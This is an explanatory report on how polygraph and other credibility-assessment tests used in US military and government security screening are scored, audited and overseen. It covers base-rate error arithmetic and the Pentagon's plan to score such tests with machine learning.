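# Algorithms that score testimony in military and government security screening: oversight, audit and appeal

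## How a credibility test becomes a score, and a score a decision

Credibility assessment is the US Defense Department's term for any technique that judges a person's truthfulness from bodily, behavioural or verbal signs. Governments use such techniques in security screening, which means testing or questioning people to decide who may see secrets, hold a sensitive post, enter a base, board a flight or cross a border. Most of those people are under no particular suspicion. The best-known technique is the polygraph, an instrument that records breathing, heart activity and skin conductance while a person answers set questions. Historians usually credit it to John Larson, a police officer with a doctorate in physiology who took such measurements in 1921, according to Undark, in *Polygraphs Aren't Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?*

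Newer techniques measure other signs, such as eye movements, voice or choice of words, but most work like the polygraph. Someone asks questions and an instrument measures the reactions. A person or a program turns the measurements into a score and compares it with a cutoff, the value at which the verdict changes from truthful to deceptive. The verdict then goes to an official who may never have met the person tested.

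In American defence vetting, an adjudicator uses the whole file to decide whether to grant a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. The Department of Defense instruction *Polygraph and Credibility Assessment (PCA) Procedures* (2010, last amended in 2020) provides for two kinds of screening test. The narrower one covers espionage, terrorism, sabotage, mishandling of classified information and unauthorised foreign contacts. The wider one also covers falsified security forms, serious crime and illegal drugs.

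### The interview, the questions and the recording

A polygraph examination begins with a long pre-test interview. The examiner, a specialist trained to conduct and interpret the test, obtains consent, explains the instrument and tells the examinee that he or she may stop at any time. The examiner must also go through every question before recording anything, so that none comes as a surprise. Much of the test depends on this interview. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), the main scientific review of the subject, gives the example "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A conscientious employee may remember a careless remark in a corridor and feel that "no" is a lie. Unless examiner and examinee first agree on what would deserve a "yes", the reaction to the question means little. The Council found no agency with clear and stable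 criteria for judging such answers.

In a laboratory study published in the American Polygraph Association's journal *Polygraph* (2008), Stuart Senter, James Waller and Donald Krapohl tested 69 army trainees, about half of whom had planted a simulated bomb beside a road on the researchers' instructions. Examiners asked every trainee relevant questions, which concern the matter under test ("Did you place that bomb near that road?"), interspersed with comparison questions about ordinary dishonesty ("Did you ever tell a lie to someone who trusted you?"). They also asked a few irrelevant questions, such as whether the lights were on, which served as buffers and were not scored.

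The method depends on the comparison question, which asks about a kind of lie that almost everyone has told and that most people deny or feel uneasy about. A person with nothing to hide about the bomb should therefore react more to the comparison question than to the relevant one, while the person who planted it should do the opposite. In a variant called the directed lie, the examiner tells the examinee to answer the comparison question falsely. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute (1995) tested a stricter format for screening, the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. It fixes the order of the questions, counts at most three repetitions and compares every relevant question with the same comparison questions. This uniformity makes the charts easier to score by computer.

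During the recording, the trainees wore two rubber tubes round the chest and abdomen, a blood pressure cuff on the arm and two sensors on the palm. The examiner asked a question every 20 to 25 seconds and ran through the list three times, deflating the cuff in between. The recording lasted 15 to 20 minutes and followed an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

### From chart to verdict

An examiner scores the charts by hand by comparing reactions in pairs. Senter and colleagues used a common method, in which the scorer compared the reaction to each relevant question with the larger of the reactions to the two neighbouring comparison questions. The scorer did this separately for breathing, skin conductance and cardiovascular activity. The scorer gave −1, −2 or −3 if the reaction to the relevant question was stronger, depending on the size of the difference, +1 to +3 if the reaction to the comparison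 question was stronger, and 0 if there was no visible difference.

Three channels and three repetitions give nine scores for each relevant question, so its total can range from −27 to +27. A total of −3 or lower on either relevant question meant "deceptive", and +3 or higher on both meant "truthful". Any other result meant "no opinion" and led to three more charts. The cutoffs are close to the middle of the scale, so one strong reaction is enough for a verdict of deception if the other eight comparisons are level.

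The study's scorers correctly classified about 92% of the truthful trainees and 76% of the deceptive ones. The original examiner and a second scorer, who did not know the examiner's opinion, agreed in 93% of cases. These figures are respectable, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had ground truth (independent knowledge of who lied) and every question concerned one recent, unmistakable act.

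Defence examiners may report a screening result only as "significant response", "no significant response" or "no opinion". Immediately after the scoring, the examiner holds a post-test interview to ask about any question that remains unresolved. A further test may follow. The federal *TES Administration Guide*, written for the espionage and sabotage test, describes "successive hurdles", in which the second examination uses another format and concentrates on the topic that caused the reaction.

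The test produces two records. The technical report holds the physiological recordings, the examiner's notes and the reviewer's comments, and the testing organisation keeps it for at least 35 years. The shorter Report of Examination goes to the office that requested the test and may enter the adjudication file. The Department of Defense lists what the shorter report must contain, including the relevant questions, the result, any admissions and the reviewer's name, but the list does not include a numerical score or an error rate. An adjudicator can therefore receive a result without learning how close the score was to the cutoff. With some exceptions, the rules bar adjudicators from acting against a person on an unresolved test alone.

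### Computer scoring before machine learning

Software can be used at nearly every one of these steps. It can present the questions, clean the signals, mark a cough or a movement as unusable, score the charts, apply the cutoff, or check a finished examination for errors. Accountability depends heavily on how the program's output is used. If the program prints a probability and the examiner considers it when forming an opinion, the examiner is still responsible for the result. Other tools produce the result directly. The handheld device that American forces took to Iraq and Afghanistan runs an algorithm that evaluates the responses, and its operator needs far less training than an examiner. In practice, output meant to assist an examiner can become the decision through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it.

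Computer scoring of polygraph tests long predates Polygraph Next, the Pentagon's plan to score them with machine learning. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed PolyScore in the 1990s using charts from real criminal cases. The National Research Council reconstructed, as far as it could, how the program works. PolyScore first removes slow drifts from the signals, separates the pulse from slower changes in blood volume, and discards distorted stretches. It then computes features, numbers that describe a reaction, such as its height, its delay or the length of the traced line. It measures each reaction to a relevant question relative to the same person's reactions to comparison questions, so that people who react strongly and people who react weakly can be scored on the same scale.

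The features then go into a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature, and each b is a weight that the developers estimated from cases they had already labelled deceptive or truthful. This is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than current machine learning. A second formula squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

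One published set of weights assigns +5.5 to the range of the skin response and −2.6 to a measure of breathing. If an examinee starts at a 50% probability of deception and the skin feature rises by half a unit while all else stays the same, the score rises by 2.75 and the probability rises to 94%. PolyScore's cutoffs were 95% for deception and 5% for truthfulness, with no verdict in between, so this examinee would fall just short of a finding of deception.

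Version 5.1 replaced the regression with a small neural network that used 22 features. The developers had picked these from about 10,000 candidates using a database of only 1,488 cases. This raises the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training cases and does worse on new ones. The laboratory held back a quarter of the cases for testing, but the Council thought this only partly met the concern. The laboratory also refused to tell the Council which features it had chosen. The labels were another problem, since some rested on confessions and others on agreement between examiners. The Council rejected such agreement as a standard of truth because it shows only that examiners think alike.

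Unlike PolyScore, OSS-3, the third version of the Objective Scoring System, is open. Its developers, Raymond Nelson, Krapohl and Mark Handler, published its features, weights and norms in 2008. The program uses one measurement each from the breathing, skin and cardiovascular traces. It divides the reaction to a relevant question by the average reaction to the comparison questions, then takes the logarithm of that ratio so that reactions twice as strong and half as strong lie equally far from zero. Skin conductance counts for half of the combined score, the cardiovascular trace for a third and breathing for the rest. Low scores point to deception. In the development sample, deceptive examinees averaged −0.59 (standard deviation 0.62) and truthful ones +0.52 (standard deviation 0.50).

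An examinee who scores −0.5 is about two standard deviations below the truthful average. Only about 2% of truthful people would score that low, which is under the program's 5% threshold, so the program reports deception. The chance that this examinee is truthful is a different figure, and calculating it requires knowing how many people in the group are lying. The developers describe the thresholds as matters of administrative policy as much as of science.

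On 100 further cases, OSS-3 did better than nine of ten human scorers, who agreed with one another only moderately (0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The program also has the advantage of always giving the same chart the same score. But the developers ran this comparison themselves, on investigations of single known events. Nelson and Handler (2012), in *Monte Carlo Study of Criterion Validity of the Directed Lie Screening Test*, later adapted the method to a screening format with the help of computer simulation, which cannot test it on real spies.

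Andrew Dollins, Krapohl and Donnie Dutton got less favorable results in 1997, when they sent 97 confirmed criminal cases to the makers of five programs. PolyScore classified 7 of the 41 truthful people as deceptive and 8 more as inconclusive. All five programs misclassified the same three truthful people. The cases were probably easy, since the original examiners had judged most of them correctly. The National Research Council concluded that nobody had yet done a proper independent evaluation of computer scoring, for criminal cases or for screening.

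### Controls on the human examiner

The Defense Department regulates its polygraph examiners fairly closely. Candidates need two years of investigative experience and must pass a counterintelligence polygraph themselves. They must then graduate from a course at the National Center for Credibility Assessment (NCCA), which trains federal examiners and researches new methods. The NCCA is now part of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets clearance holders. After the course, candidates complete an internship of at least six months, with at least 25 supervised examinations. To stay certified, examiners must conduct 18 examinations every six months and take 80 hours of further training every two years.

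An examiner's opinion becomes official only after a second person, the quality-control reviewer, has reviewed it. The reviewer reads the charts and the report, checks the wording of the questions, and can order a re-examination. The Department of Defense, in *Credibility Assessment (CA) Program* (2015), requires this review before anyone releases a result. In a tactical setting where no reviewer is available, whoever acts on the result before the review accepts the risk. Screening sessions must also be recorded on audio or video, so that a dispute over what the examiner said can be checked against the recording. NCCA inspectors visit each programme and re-read a random sample of its examinations.

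These controls catch sloppy work, but they have gaps. The reviewer belongs to the same organisation and sees the first examiner's opinion, unlike the second scorer in the bomb study. NCCA can widen an inspection only if the programme being inspected asks. NCCA also trains the examiners, recommends new techniques and inspects the programmes that use them. US Customs and Border Protection piloted a new screening format for almost six months in 2017, and NCCA's inspection arm then found the format effective enough, according to the agency's test procedure (CBP, 2019). The National Research Council had recommended that a substantial part of the research go to organisations with no operational duty to detect deception and no commitment to a particular technique.

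The more basic limit is that all these checks concern procedure. A reviewer can confirm that the examiner asked proper questions and scored the charts according to the rules, even when the examinee told the truth and failed. The controls also don't transfer neatly to software, because a program can't serve an internship and running it twice on the same chart doesn't provide a second opinion. The nearest equivalent would be a test on new cases where the truth is known, which the Council found missing.

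### Ten spies among ten thousand

The National Research Council committee that assessed the polygraph for personnel screening measured its accuracy using 57 studies, all of tests about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that such tests separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" among examinees untrained in countermeasures (deliberate tricks to alter the readings). It expected lower accuracy in screening, where the questions are vaguer. It also found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that resemble deception.

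The National Research Council committee expressed accuracy as an index from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86. To illustrate, the committee generously assumed 0.90 and imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A cutoff that catches 8 of the spies fails 1,606 people, 1,598 of them loyal. A higher cutoff fails only 41 people, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

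The committee called this an unacceptable choice for the Energy Department's laboratories. It concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies". The Energy Department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Giving the same test to a tenth as many people produces roughly a tenth as many false alarms, but does little to change the odds that any one person who fails has been wrongly flagged.

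Those odds depend on the base rate, the share of the people tested who really are deceptive. A much better test might have 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of liars) and 95% specificity (it clears 95% of truthful people). If scores follow the usual bell curves, this corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.99, far above what is typical in the polygraph literature. Among the same 10,000 employees, this test would flag an average of 9.5 of the 10 spies, along with 5% of the 9,990 others, or about 500 people. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 509 people flagged would be spies.

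| Test and cutoff | Spies flagged (of 10) | Truthful people flagged (of 9,990) | Share of those flagged who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, cutoff set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| National Research Council, cutoff set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |
| 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 7 | about 100 | 6.5% |

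The last row uses the performance that PolyScore's developers thought attainable on the espionage and sabotage test, based on very preliminary data with only 20 deceptive cases. Even at that accuracy, more than nine in ten of the people flagged are innocent, and three spies pass. Ben Denkinger, a psychologist who has advised on cases of false confession, is far more pessimistic. Citing evidence from the psychologist William Iacono, he told Undark that the test identifies 75% of guilty people and clears only about 57% of truthful ones. At those rates, about 4,300 loyal employees would fail.

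Bayes' rule explains why better scoring alone does not remove the problem:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

A false positive is a truthful person whom the test reports as deceptive. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999 before the test. A positive result from a test with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate multiplies those odds by 19. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only to 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. For a flagged person to be as likely a spy as not, a positive result would have to multiply the odds by 999. With sensitivity at 95%, that requires fewer than one false positive per thousand truthful people.

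The same arithmetic changes the meaning of a computer's output. PolyScore and its Utah rival, the Computerized Polygraph System, both assumed that liars and truthful people were equally common, so a reported 95% probability of deception means that the evidence favors deception by 19 to 1. In a workforce with one spy per thousand, the same evidence gives a probability of only 1.9%, and an adjudicator who took the reported 95% at face value would overestimate the probability of deception by a factor of fifty.

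Better software could lower the false positive rate, but the signals limit how far. Fear of failing the test and anxiety about the question produce the same sweating and quickened pulse as a lie, so the National Research Council expected only modest gains from better technique and interpretation. A second test would help more if its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating the 95% test on the 509 people flagged would then leave about 9 spies and 25 truthful employees. But a loyal person who reacts to the word "espionage" out of nerves is likely to react again next week, so repeating the test with the same instrument will clear fewer people than this. Medicine can use imperfect screening tests when a more accurate follow-up test exists. The Council observed that the polygraph has no such follow-up, and advised that, if agencies tested at all, a failed test should lead only to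 a detailed investigation.

The lack of follow-up matters most to the person who fails. George Maschke had held a clearance for more than 11 years when he took an FBI polygraph in 1995. He says that he told the truth and that the examiner told him he had been deceptive about keeping secrets and about foreign contacts. He later co-founded the campaigning website AntiPolygraph.org. No outsider can confirm his one-sided account, but nothing in the charts could refute it either.

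### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph often point to its effect on behavior rather than its score. People who expect a test may behave better or never apply, and those who take it tell examiners things that no background check had found. Sean Bigley, who writes on clearances, told Federal News Radio that most people seem to regard the test as "an effective scare tactic" that gets applicants to disclose details they would otherwise withhold. The American Polygraph Association goes further and argues that there is little reason to think screening tests worthless, since they record the same bodily responses as criminal tests.

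The first part of this case is plausible. The National Research Council judged from field reports and indirect evidence that polygraph testing probably deters some violations and prompts some admissions. An admission can be more useful than any polygraph chart because investigators can check it. A rigorous estimate of how many serious violations people admit under polygraph testing, compared with a good interview without the instrument, would settle much of the argument, but the Council had only field reports on this question.

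These benefits do not make the score accurate, because they come, as the Council put it, from people's beliefs about the test. An instrument that recorded nothing would draw out the same admissions for as long as examinees trusted it. The association's argument from shared physiology does not address the vaguer question and the low base rate, which make a screening result unreliable even when the sensors work perfectly. Admissions can also make the score look more accurate than it is. Defence examiners may let an admission shape the reported result, so a programme can credit the instrument with what the interview achieved. Examiners seldom learn of the test's errors. The Center for Inquiry (2005) describes a polygrapher who told Minnesota legislators in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". Hardly anyone could have shown him a mistake,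 because there was no independent way to find out who had lied.

Pressure can also produce false admissions. Denkinger and Iacono searched a registry of American exonerations and found 56 people who had taken a polygraph during interrogation and then falsely confessed. In the 36 cases with a definite result, the examiner had correctly judged only 8 to be truthful. A confession after a failed test is therefore weak proof that the test was right. The registry cannot show how often this happens because it covers only exonerations, and criminal interrogation is harsher than a clearance interview.

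The psychologist David Lykken, whom the Federation of American Scientists quotes, thought the polygraph had protected spies because colleagues stopped suspecting anyone who had passed. The test failed to detect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for years. The Council also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other safeguards. But it thought the polygraph is probably a better deterrent when people believe it is highly accurate. An agency that values the test as a deterrent therefore has a reason to say little about its error rates, which an outside reviewer would need first.

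## The Pentagon's plan to score polygraph tests with machine learning

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) wants software to take over much of the work of a polygraph examiner. Its project, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next in the 2027 budget request, would measure the body with cameras and other contactless sensors and score the readings with machine learning, in which a program learns a scoring rule from examples. The plan would also let software search for signs of deception that no examiner uses today. Programs such as PolyScore have given examiners computer scores since the 1990s, but the Defense Department's standard procedure still requires trained people to prepare the test, collect the data and analyse them by hand.

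### From research project to prototypes

The department allowed for such tools in 2007, when a new directive extended its polygraph programme to other ways of detecting deception. The directive covered "existing as well as potential techniques", according to FAS's *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007).

Since 2019, the Air Force, DCSA and university laboratories have worked on a project called Credibility Assessment Modernization. Researchers developed software for "sentiment analysis", which estimates a person's feelings, and software that looks for patterns of "deceptive speech". This history comes from presentation slides that Defense News obtained through an open records request and that Sternstein (2026) describes in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* Military Times carried the same article.

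In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose a modern polygraph. The Pentagon had a backlog of security clearances and hoped automation would help, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*. The unit asked for contactless sensors that measure breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance, pupil size and eye movements. It also wanted software to combine and score these signals, and a dashboard to show the scores during the assessment.

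In the solicitation, the Pentagon asks for "an automated scoring option in lieu of CA scoring performed by humans", where CA stands for credibility assessment. It also asks for sensors "validated against current CA measures", which in practice means against the readings of the existing polygraph. A camera can pass that test by reproducing what the polygraph's cuff and rubber tubes would have recorded, but passing would not show that the readings separate liars from truthful people.

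The unit planned to compare scoring and sensing technologies, then validate and improve the prototypes in the laboratory, and then accredit them for Pentagon networks. These steps include no trial on real screening cases before deployment. A successful prototype could also lead to a production contract without further competition.

The unit chose two companies, Presage Technologies and Altec Research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* that Presage says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and that Altec built a prototype that tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. The National Center for Credibility Assessment (NCCA) joined the project as a partner, as did Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Maryland and Columbia University. According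 to Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*, the universities were to check the prototypes against health-care standards, the department's ethical principles for AI and its rules for fielding new equipment.

Bringing in four universities partly follows the National Research Council's advice that organisations with no commitment to a technique should do much of the research. But a health-care standard can establish only that a camera measures a pulse correctly, not whether the pulse reveals a lie.

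### The 2027 request and the hunt for leaks

DCSA has asked for about $30.3 million over five years, with $6.42 million for fiscal 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million for each year from 2028 to 2031. According to Stanciuc, the request covers AI scoring, decision aids, standoff sensing (measuring bodily signals without attaching anything to the person) and cloud storage with tools for analysing the stored data. Military Times puts the price at $31 million and includes thermal cameras to look for changes in blood flow that can accompany stress. The final cost may be higher because, according to Digital Trends, the budget lists the programme's overall cost as "continuing".

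Congress had not approved the request by 25 September 2026, less than a week before the fiscal year began. The Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for research and development for the same fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), so Polygraph Next would receive about one dollar in every 53,500 requested. Congress can easily approve such a small item without discussing the test's accuracy.

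Earlier spending is also hard to follow because the work has had several names. HigherGov lists a "Reimagining Polygraph" initiative in another Defense Department budget line, and Biometric Update found NCCA's research on eye movements under "Insider Threat" in the 2025 budget papers. DCSA wants the new tool for detecting insider threats as well as for vetting, so people who already hold clearances could be subject to it.

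The request came as the Pentagon was using polygraphs more often to find out who was talking to reporters. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff issued a memo on leaks, and staff could face polygraphs in the inquiry that followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation that could include polygraphs* (2025). By late April the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were also using polygraphs to find leakers, as Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reports. The White House told Hegseth to stop after one of his advisers warned senior officials that he might soon have to take a test, according to a Washington Post account cited by Macias (2025) in *White House orders Hegseth to stop polygraphs on Pentagon staff*. By October the Pentagon was planning random polygraph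 tests at its headquarters, according to Horton, Copp and Nakashima (2025), quoted in *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers*. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer. The tests came shortly after news reports that the war with Iran had depleted American munitions, according to Mediaite's *Leakers Tell New York Times the Pentagon Administered Polygraph Tests*.

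A leak inquiry suits the polygraph better than general screening does, because the examiner can ask about one known disclosure, but the test's accuracy is still poor. The American Polygraph Association claims an accuracy of 80% to 94%, according to Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA*. If one of the 50 people was the leaker and these rates hold for truthful people, between 3 and 10 of the 49 innocent people would fail. Investigators could not tell from the charts which of those who failed was the leaker, or whether the leaker was among them.

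### What the released slides describe

DCSA's slides, which date from 2021 to 2025, cover much more than scoring polygraph charts. One undated slide describes how the Air Force collected "deception-related" text to build a "deep learning model", a program that finds patterns in very large datasets. The Air Force trained an early version on text from Twitter and Reddit and on vocabulary collections such as WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

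Farakh Zaman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research said in July 2026 that baseline training on Twitter helps the algorithms interpret slang and everyday vocabulary. This explanation is reasonable, since many language programs start this way. To detect lies, the algorithms must also be trained on statements that someone knows to be true or false. Zaman acknowledged that the software needed "further rigorous testing, validation and a clear transition path" before anyone fielded a prototype.

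A slide from May 2025 shows a flowchart of an automated interview. A computer-generated avatar interviews a person who has applied for a clearance. A camera and a microphone send video, sound and a transcript to several large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The software estimates the applicant's emotional state and shows the estimate to a human investigator, who watches the interview and types questions for the avatar to ask.

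Another undated slide sets a target of 75% accuracy for software that interprets an interviewee's feelings from language. The figure means little without a list of the feelings, since choosing correctly between two is much easier than choosing among ten. Correctly detecting fear also wouldn't show that an applicant is lying, since a frightened applicant may be hiding something or may just need the job.

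If the 75% figure carried over to detecting lies and held equally for liars and truthful people, which is a generous assumption, a positive result would triple the odds of deception (75% divided by 25%). In the National Research Council's hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees with 10 spies, the software would flag 7 or 8 spies and about 2,500 loyal people.

### July and September 2026

In July 2026 Pentagon officials presented this kind of analysis as part of the polygraph's future. One official, speaking anonymously, called the AI models part of a several-year "transformation". The official used the names Polygraph+ and Credibility Assessment Modernization interchangeably. Zaman wrote that the algorithms processed "subtle physiological, vocal and linguistic cues". He expected the algorithms to give investigators a more objective baseline and show where a human should ask further questions.

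DCSA gave a different account on 30 September, which Sternstein reported on 5 October. The agency said that "active research and development" for a project called "Modernizing Polygraph" did not include large language models or generative AI (programs that create new text, images or sound). It also ruled out coding facial expressions and analyzing voices, though it said it would keep monitoring such technologies in case they became useful. According to the agency, neither the Air Force nor the university that drew the avatar flowchart is involved in the current phase. On 2 October, DCSA declined to say more about the project's scope or explain why it had left out voices and faces.

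The agency issued this statement after Defense News asked it to respond to criticism from lawyers, scientists and AI auditors. DCSA may have dropped the tools because of the criticism, ended the work earlier for other reasons, or never counted it as part of the polygraph project. The word "active" fits all three explanations.

The statement's central term is also unclear. DCSA excluded "generative super intelligence, also known as artificial intelligence". Read literally, this could mean that the project contains no AI, which would contradict the agency's request for money for AI scoring. DCSA more probably meant only generative AI, which creates new content such as text or images. The exclusion would then not cover a program that turns a pulse trace into a probability of deception.

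| Technology | Where it appeared earlier | DCSA's statement of 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scoring algorithms and decision aids | 2023 solicitation, 2027 budget request | Not excluded |
| Thermal cameras and other contactless sensors | 2023 solicitation, 2027 budget request | Not excluded |
| Models that search language for "deceptive speech" | Slides on work since 2019 | Not addressed |
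| Large language models that estimate emotions | Flowchart of May 2025 | Excluded from active research |
| Facial coding and vocal analysis | Slides and July statements | Excluded from active research, but still monitored |

The scoring algorithms are the most important omission, because they would produce the result that goes into a person's file. DCSA has not explained which examinations the algorithms are trained on, who will set the cutoff or whether an examiner may overrule the score. It is also unclear whether the models for deceptive speech are finished, abandoned or in use somewhere else. Altec's prototype measures facial temperature and pores but does not code expressions, so work on it could continue without contradicting the statement. If "Modernizing Polygraph" is a separate project from Polygraph Next, the exclusions may not apply to the project that DCSA has asked Congress to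 fund.

### The case for a machine score

The department's argument starts from the inconsistency of human scorers. The official who spoke in July promised "standardized, objective data analysis", and the argument has some merit. In the OSS-3 comparison, human scorers agreed only moderately about the same charts. Two applicants with identical reactions ought to get the same result, and a program can guarantee that. But a program with a badly chosen cutoff will fail the same kind of truthful person at every site that uses it, whereas an examiner who reads charts too harshly harms only the people he or she tests, and a colleague may notice.

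DCSA also says that contactless monitoring could reduce the inconsistencies caused by sensor setup and speed up assessments, according to Digital Trends. This is plausible for a person who sits still in good light, but cameras introduce their own errors when people move. A score that combines many measurements might also be harder to manipulate. Clubic mentions the claim that a tack hidden in a shoe is enough to exaggerate the baseline reactions that the examiner compares with reactions to the relevant questions. This trick might not work against a model that uses ten signals, but someone would have to test that with people who were trying to cheat.

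Officials say the software will only assist. The anonymous official called AI "a force multiplier for our human investigators, not a replacement". But the solicitation asks for automated scoring in place of human scoring, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless a human still conducts the interview and signs the report.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented polygraph examiners and people with revoked clearances, has a different concern. At present, the instrument records physical responses and the examiner forms an opinion. In the planned system, he told Defense News, "AI would be taking the polygraph readings and rendering an opinion" to the examiner. An examiner who disagreed would have to explain why, and automation bias makes disagreement less likely. The quality-control reviewer might see the same machine score.

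Zaid does not oppose better technology, but he wants proof that it is better. Greg Rinckey, a former army lawyer who now represents people in clearance cases, considers the current equipment so outdated that any more reliable test would be "a step up". He also asked what research has found about accuracy. DCSA could answer both men with error rates from people whose truthfulness it had established independently, but getting those rates is the project's biggest difficulty.

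### Training a model without knowing who lied

Kyri Kotsoglou, a law professor at Northumbria University, told MIT Technology Review that adding AI to the polygraph combines the worst of both worlds. AI may find new patterns in bodily data, but nobody can show that the patterns indicate lies without knowing who lied in the earlier tests. Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026) reports that Kotsoglou's colleague Marion Oswald made the same point. Oswald also thinks that such tests serve mainly to intimidate people and extract confessions. If so, an agency might be satisfied with a machine that only seemed accurate.

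A scoring model learns from examples, each consisting of the measurements from one examination and a label, "deceptive" or "truthful". Training adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible, so it also learns any mistakes in them. Suppose DCSA took the labels from past examiners' verdicts, and those examiners were as accurate as the scorers in the simulated bomb study. A model that copied the verdicts perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but it would be right about only 92% of truthful people and 76% of liars.

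Confessions mostly come from people who have already failed the polygraph, so using them as labels can make the test look better at catching liars than it is. If 100 liars took the test, for example, 76 might fail and 24 pass. If investigators then questioned the 76 and half of them confessed, the agency would have 38 confirmed liars, all of whom had failed. Anyone who studied only those 38 would conclude that the test never misses a liar. The 24 who passed would be missing from the data because nobody had a reason to question them.

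The anonymous official said that the department's models learn mainly from "laboratory-controlled studies using volunteer participants". This solves the labelling problem, since the researchers tell some volunteers to lie. But a volunteer who fails loses at most a small reward, so truthful volunteers have little reason to be afraid. A model can therefore learn that strong reactions mean deception, and then mistake truthful officers for liars because they are terrified of losing their careers. Laboratory studies also often have about as many liars as truthful people, so a model trained on them will overstate the probability of deception in screening, as PolyScore did, unless someone corrects it for the base rate.

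Researchers usually know who lied only in laboratory studies, where subjects lack the fear present in field tests, but they can sometimes establish the truth in the field too. The best example in this literature concerns voice analysis. *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008), a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, describes a study that asked 319 people in jail about recent drug use and then checked their answers with drug tests. One voice program identified 20% of those who lied and another identified 8%. For every correct detection, the first gave 5 false alarms and the second about 14. The study worked because a chemical test could independently check the answers, and no such test exists for espionage or for a leak to a newspaper.

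DCSA's planned central data store could help a little. If the agency kept every score and later added what investigators found, it could at least count the known spies and leakers who had passed. It could rarely confirm that a person who failed was loyal, and failing a loyal person is the error that matters most to the people tested. DCSA also wants to use the stored data to find new "diagnostic features". That search would run the same risk of overfitting as the development of PolyScore, with less certainty about who had lied.

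### Reading the body from a distance

Contactless sensors add another source of error. A camera first has to measure the pulse correctly. The pulse then has to indicate stress, and the stress has to come from lying and not from fear of the test. In a review for the Defense Department, the JASON scientists found that the published literature did not document even the first step. They concluded that "no compelling evidence yet exists to support remote monitoring of physiological signals" in real operations.

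Some of the studies they examined had basic flaws. One group measured heartbeats by pointing a laser at the skin over an artery in the neck, while subjects lay still with a reflective strip on the skin. The researchers tested the laser against an electrocardiogram, the standard contact instrument, but they also used the electrocardiogram to decide where to look for each beat in the laser signal. The two were therefore almost certain to agree. Another group used radar to detect breathing through a hollow concrete wall 20 centimetres thick, but had published no validation experiment in a peer-reviewed journal.

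Thermal cameras did somewhat better at measuring the pulse. In a study of 34 people at rest, the camera's estimates of heart rate agreed closely with readings from a sensor on the body, although the researchers ran no statistical tests. The camera had to be within a few feet of the person, and an analyst had to draw a line over the artery by hand.

The evidence that thermal cameras can detect lies was weaker. One study of 39 people reported a success rate of 87.2%, based on the warmth of the skin around the eyes. Keller-McNulty and colleagues found that the unprocessed signals had correctly identified only 54% of the deceptive people and 60% of the truthful ones, little better than chance. The study's researchers then smoothed the temperature signal, which changed 14 verdicts, 13 of them from wrong to right, and raised the number of correct verdicts from 22 to 34. The paper did not explain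 why the smoothing was necessary. If researchers choose such a step after seeing the results, the method can score well on the people in the study but fail on others.

Even an accurate pulse reading is hard to interpret. According to the review, 72 beats per minute may be a sign of calm in an ordinary adult but of stress in a trained athlete, whose resting rate may be below 50. A system for military staff would test many such people, so it would need each person's resting rate as well as their rate during the questions. The polygraph's comparison questions partly address this problem, and a camera would still need something like them.

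The panel also examined a portable screening unit that the Department of Homeland Security's research arm was developing. The unit would combine seven kinds of measurement, including facial temperature and the number of open pores, both of which Altec's prototype also measures. The panel found little or no validation of any of the seven for predicting an intention to do harm. Combining them could improve accuracy in principle, but only if each sensor contributed real information. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University Rotterdam, whom Qubit also quotes, says no sign of lying appears in everyone every time.

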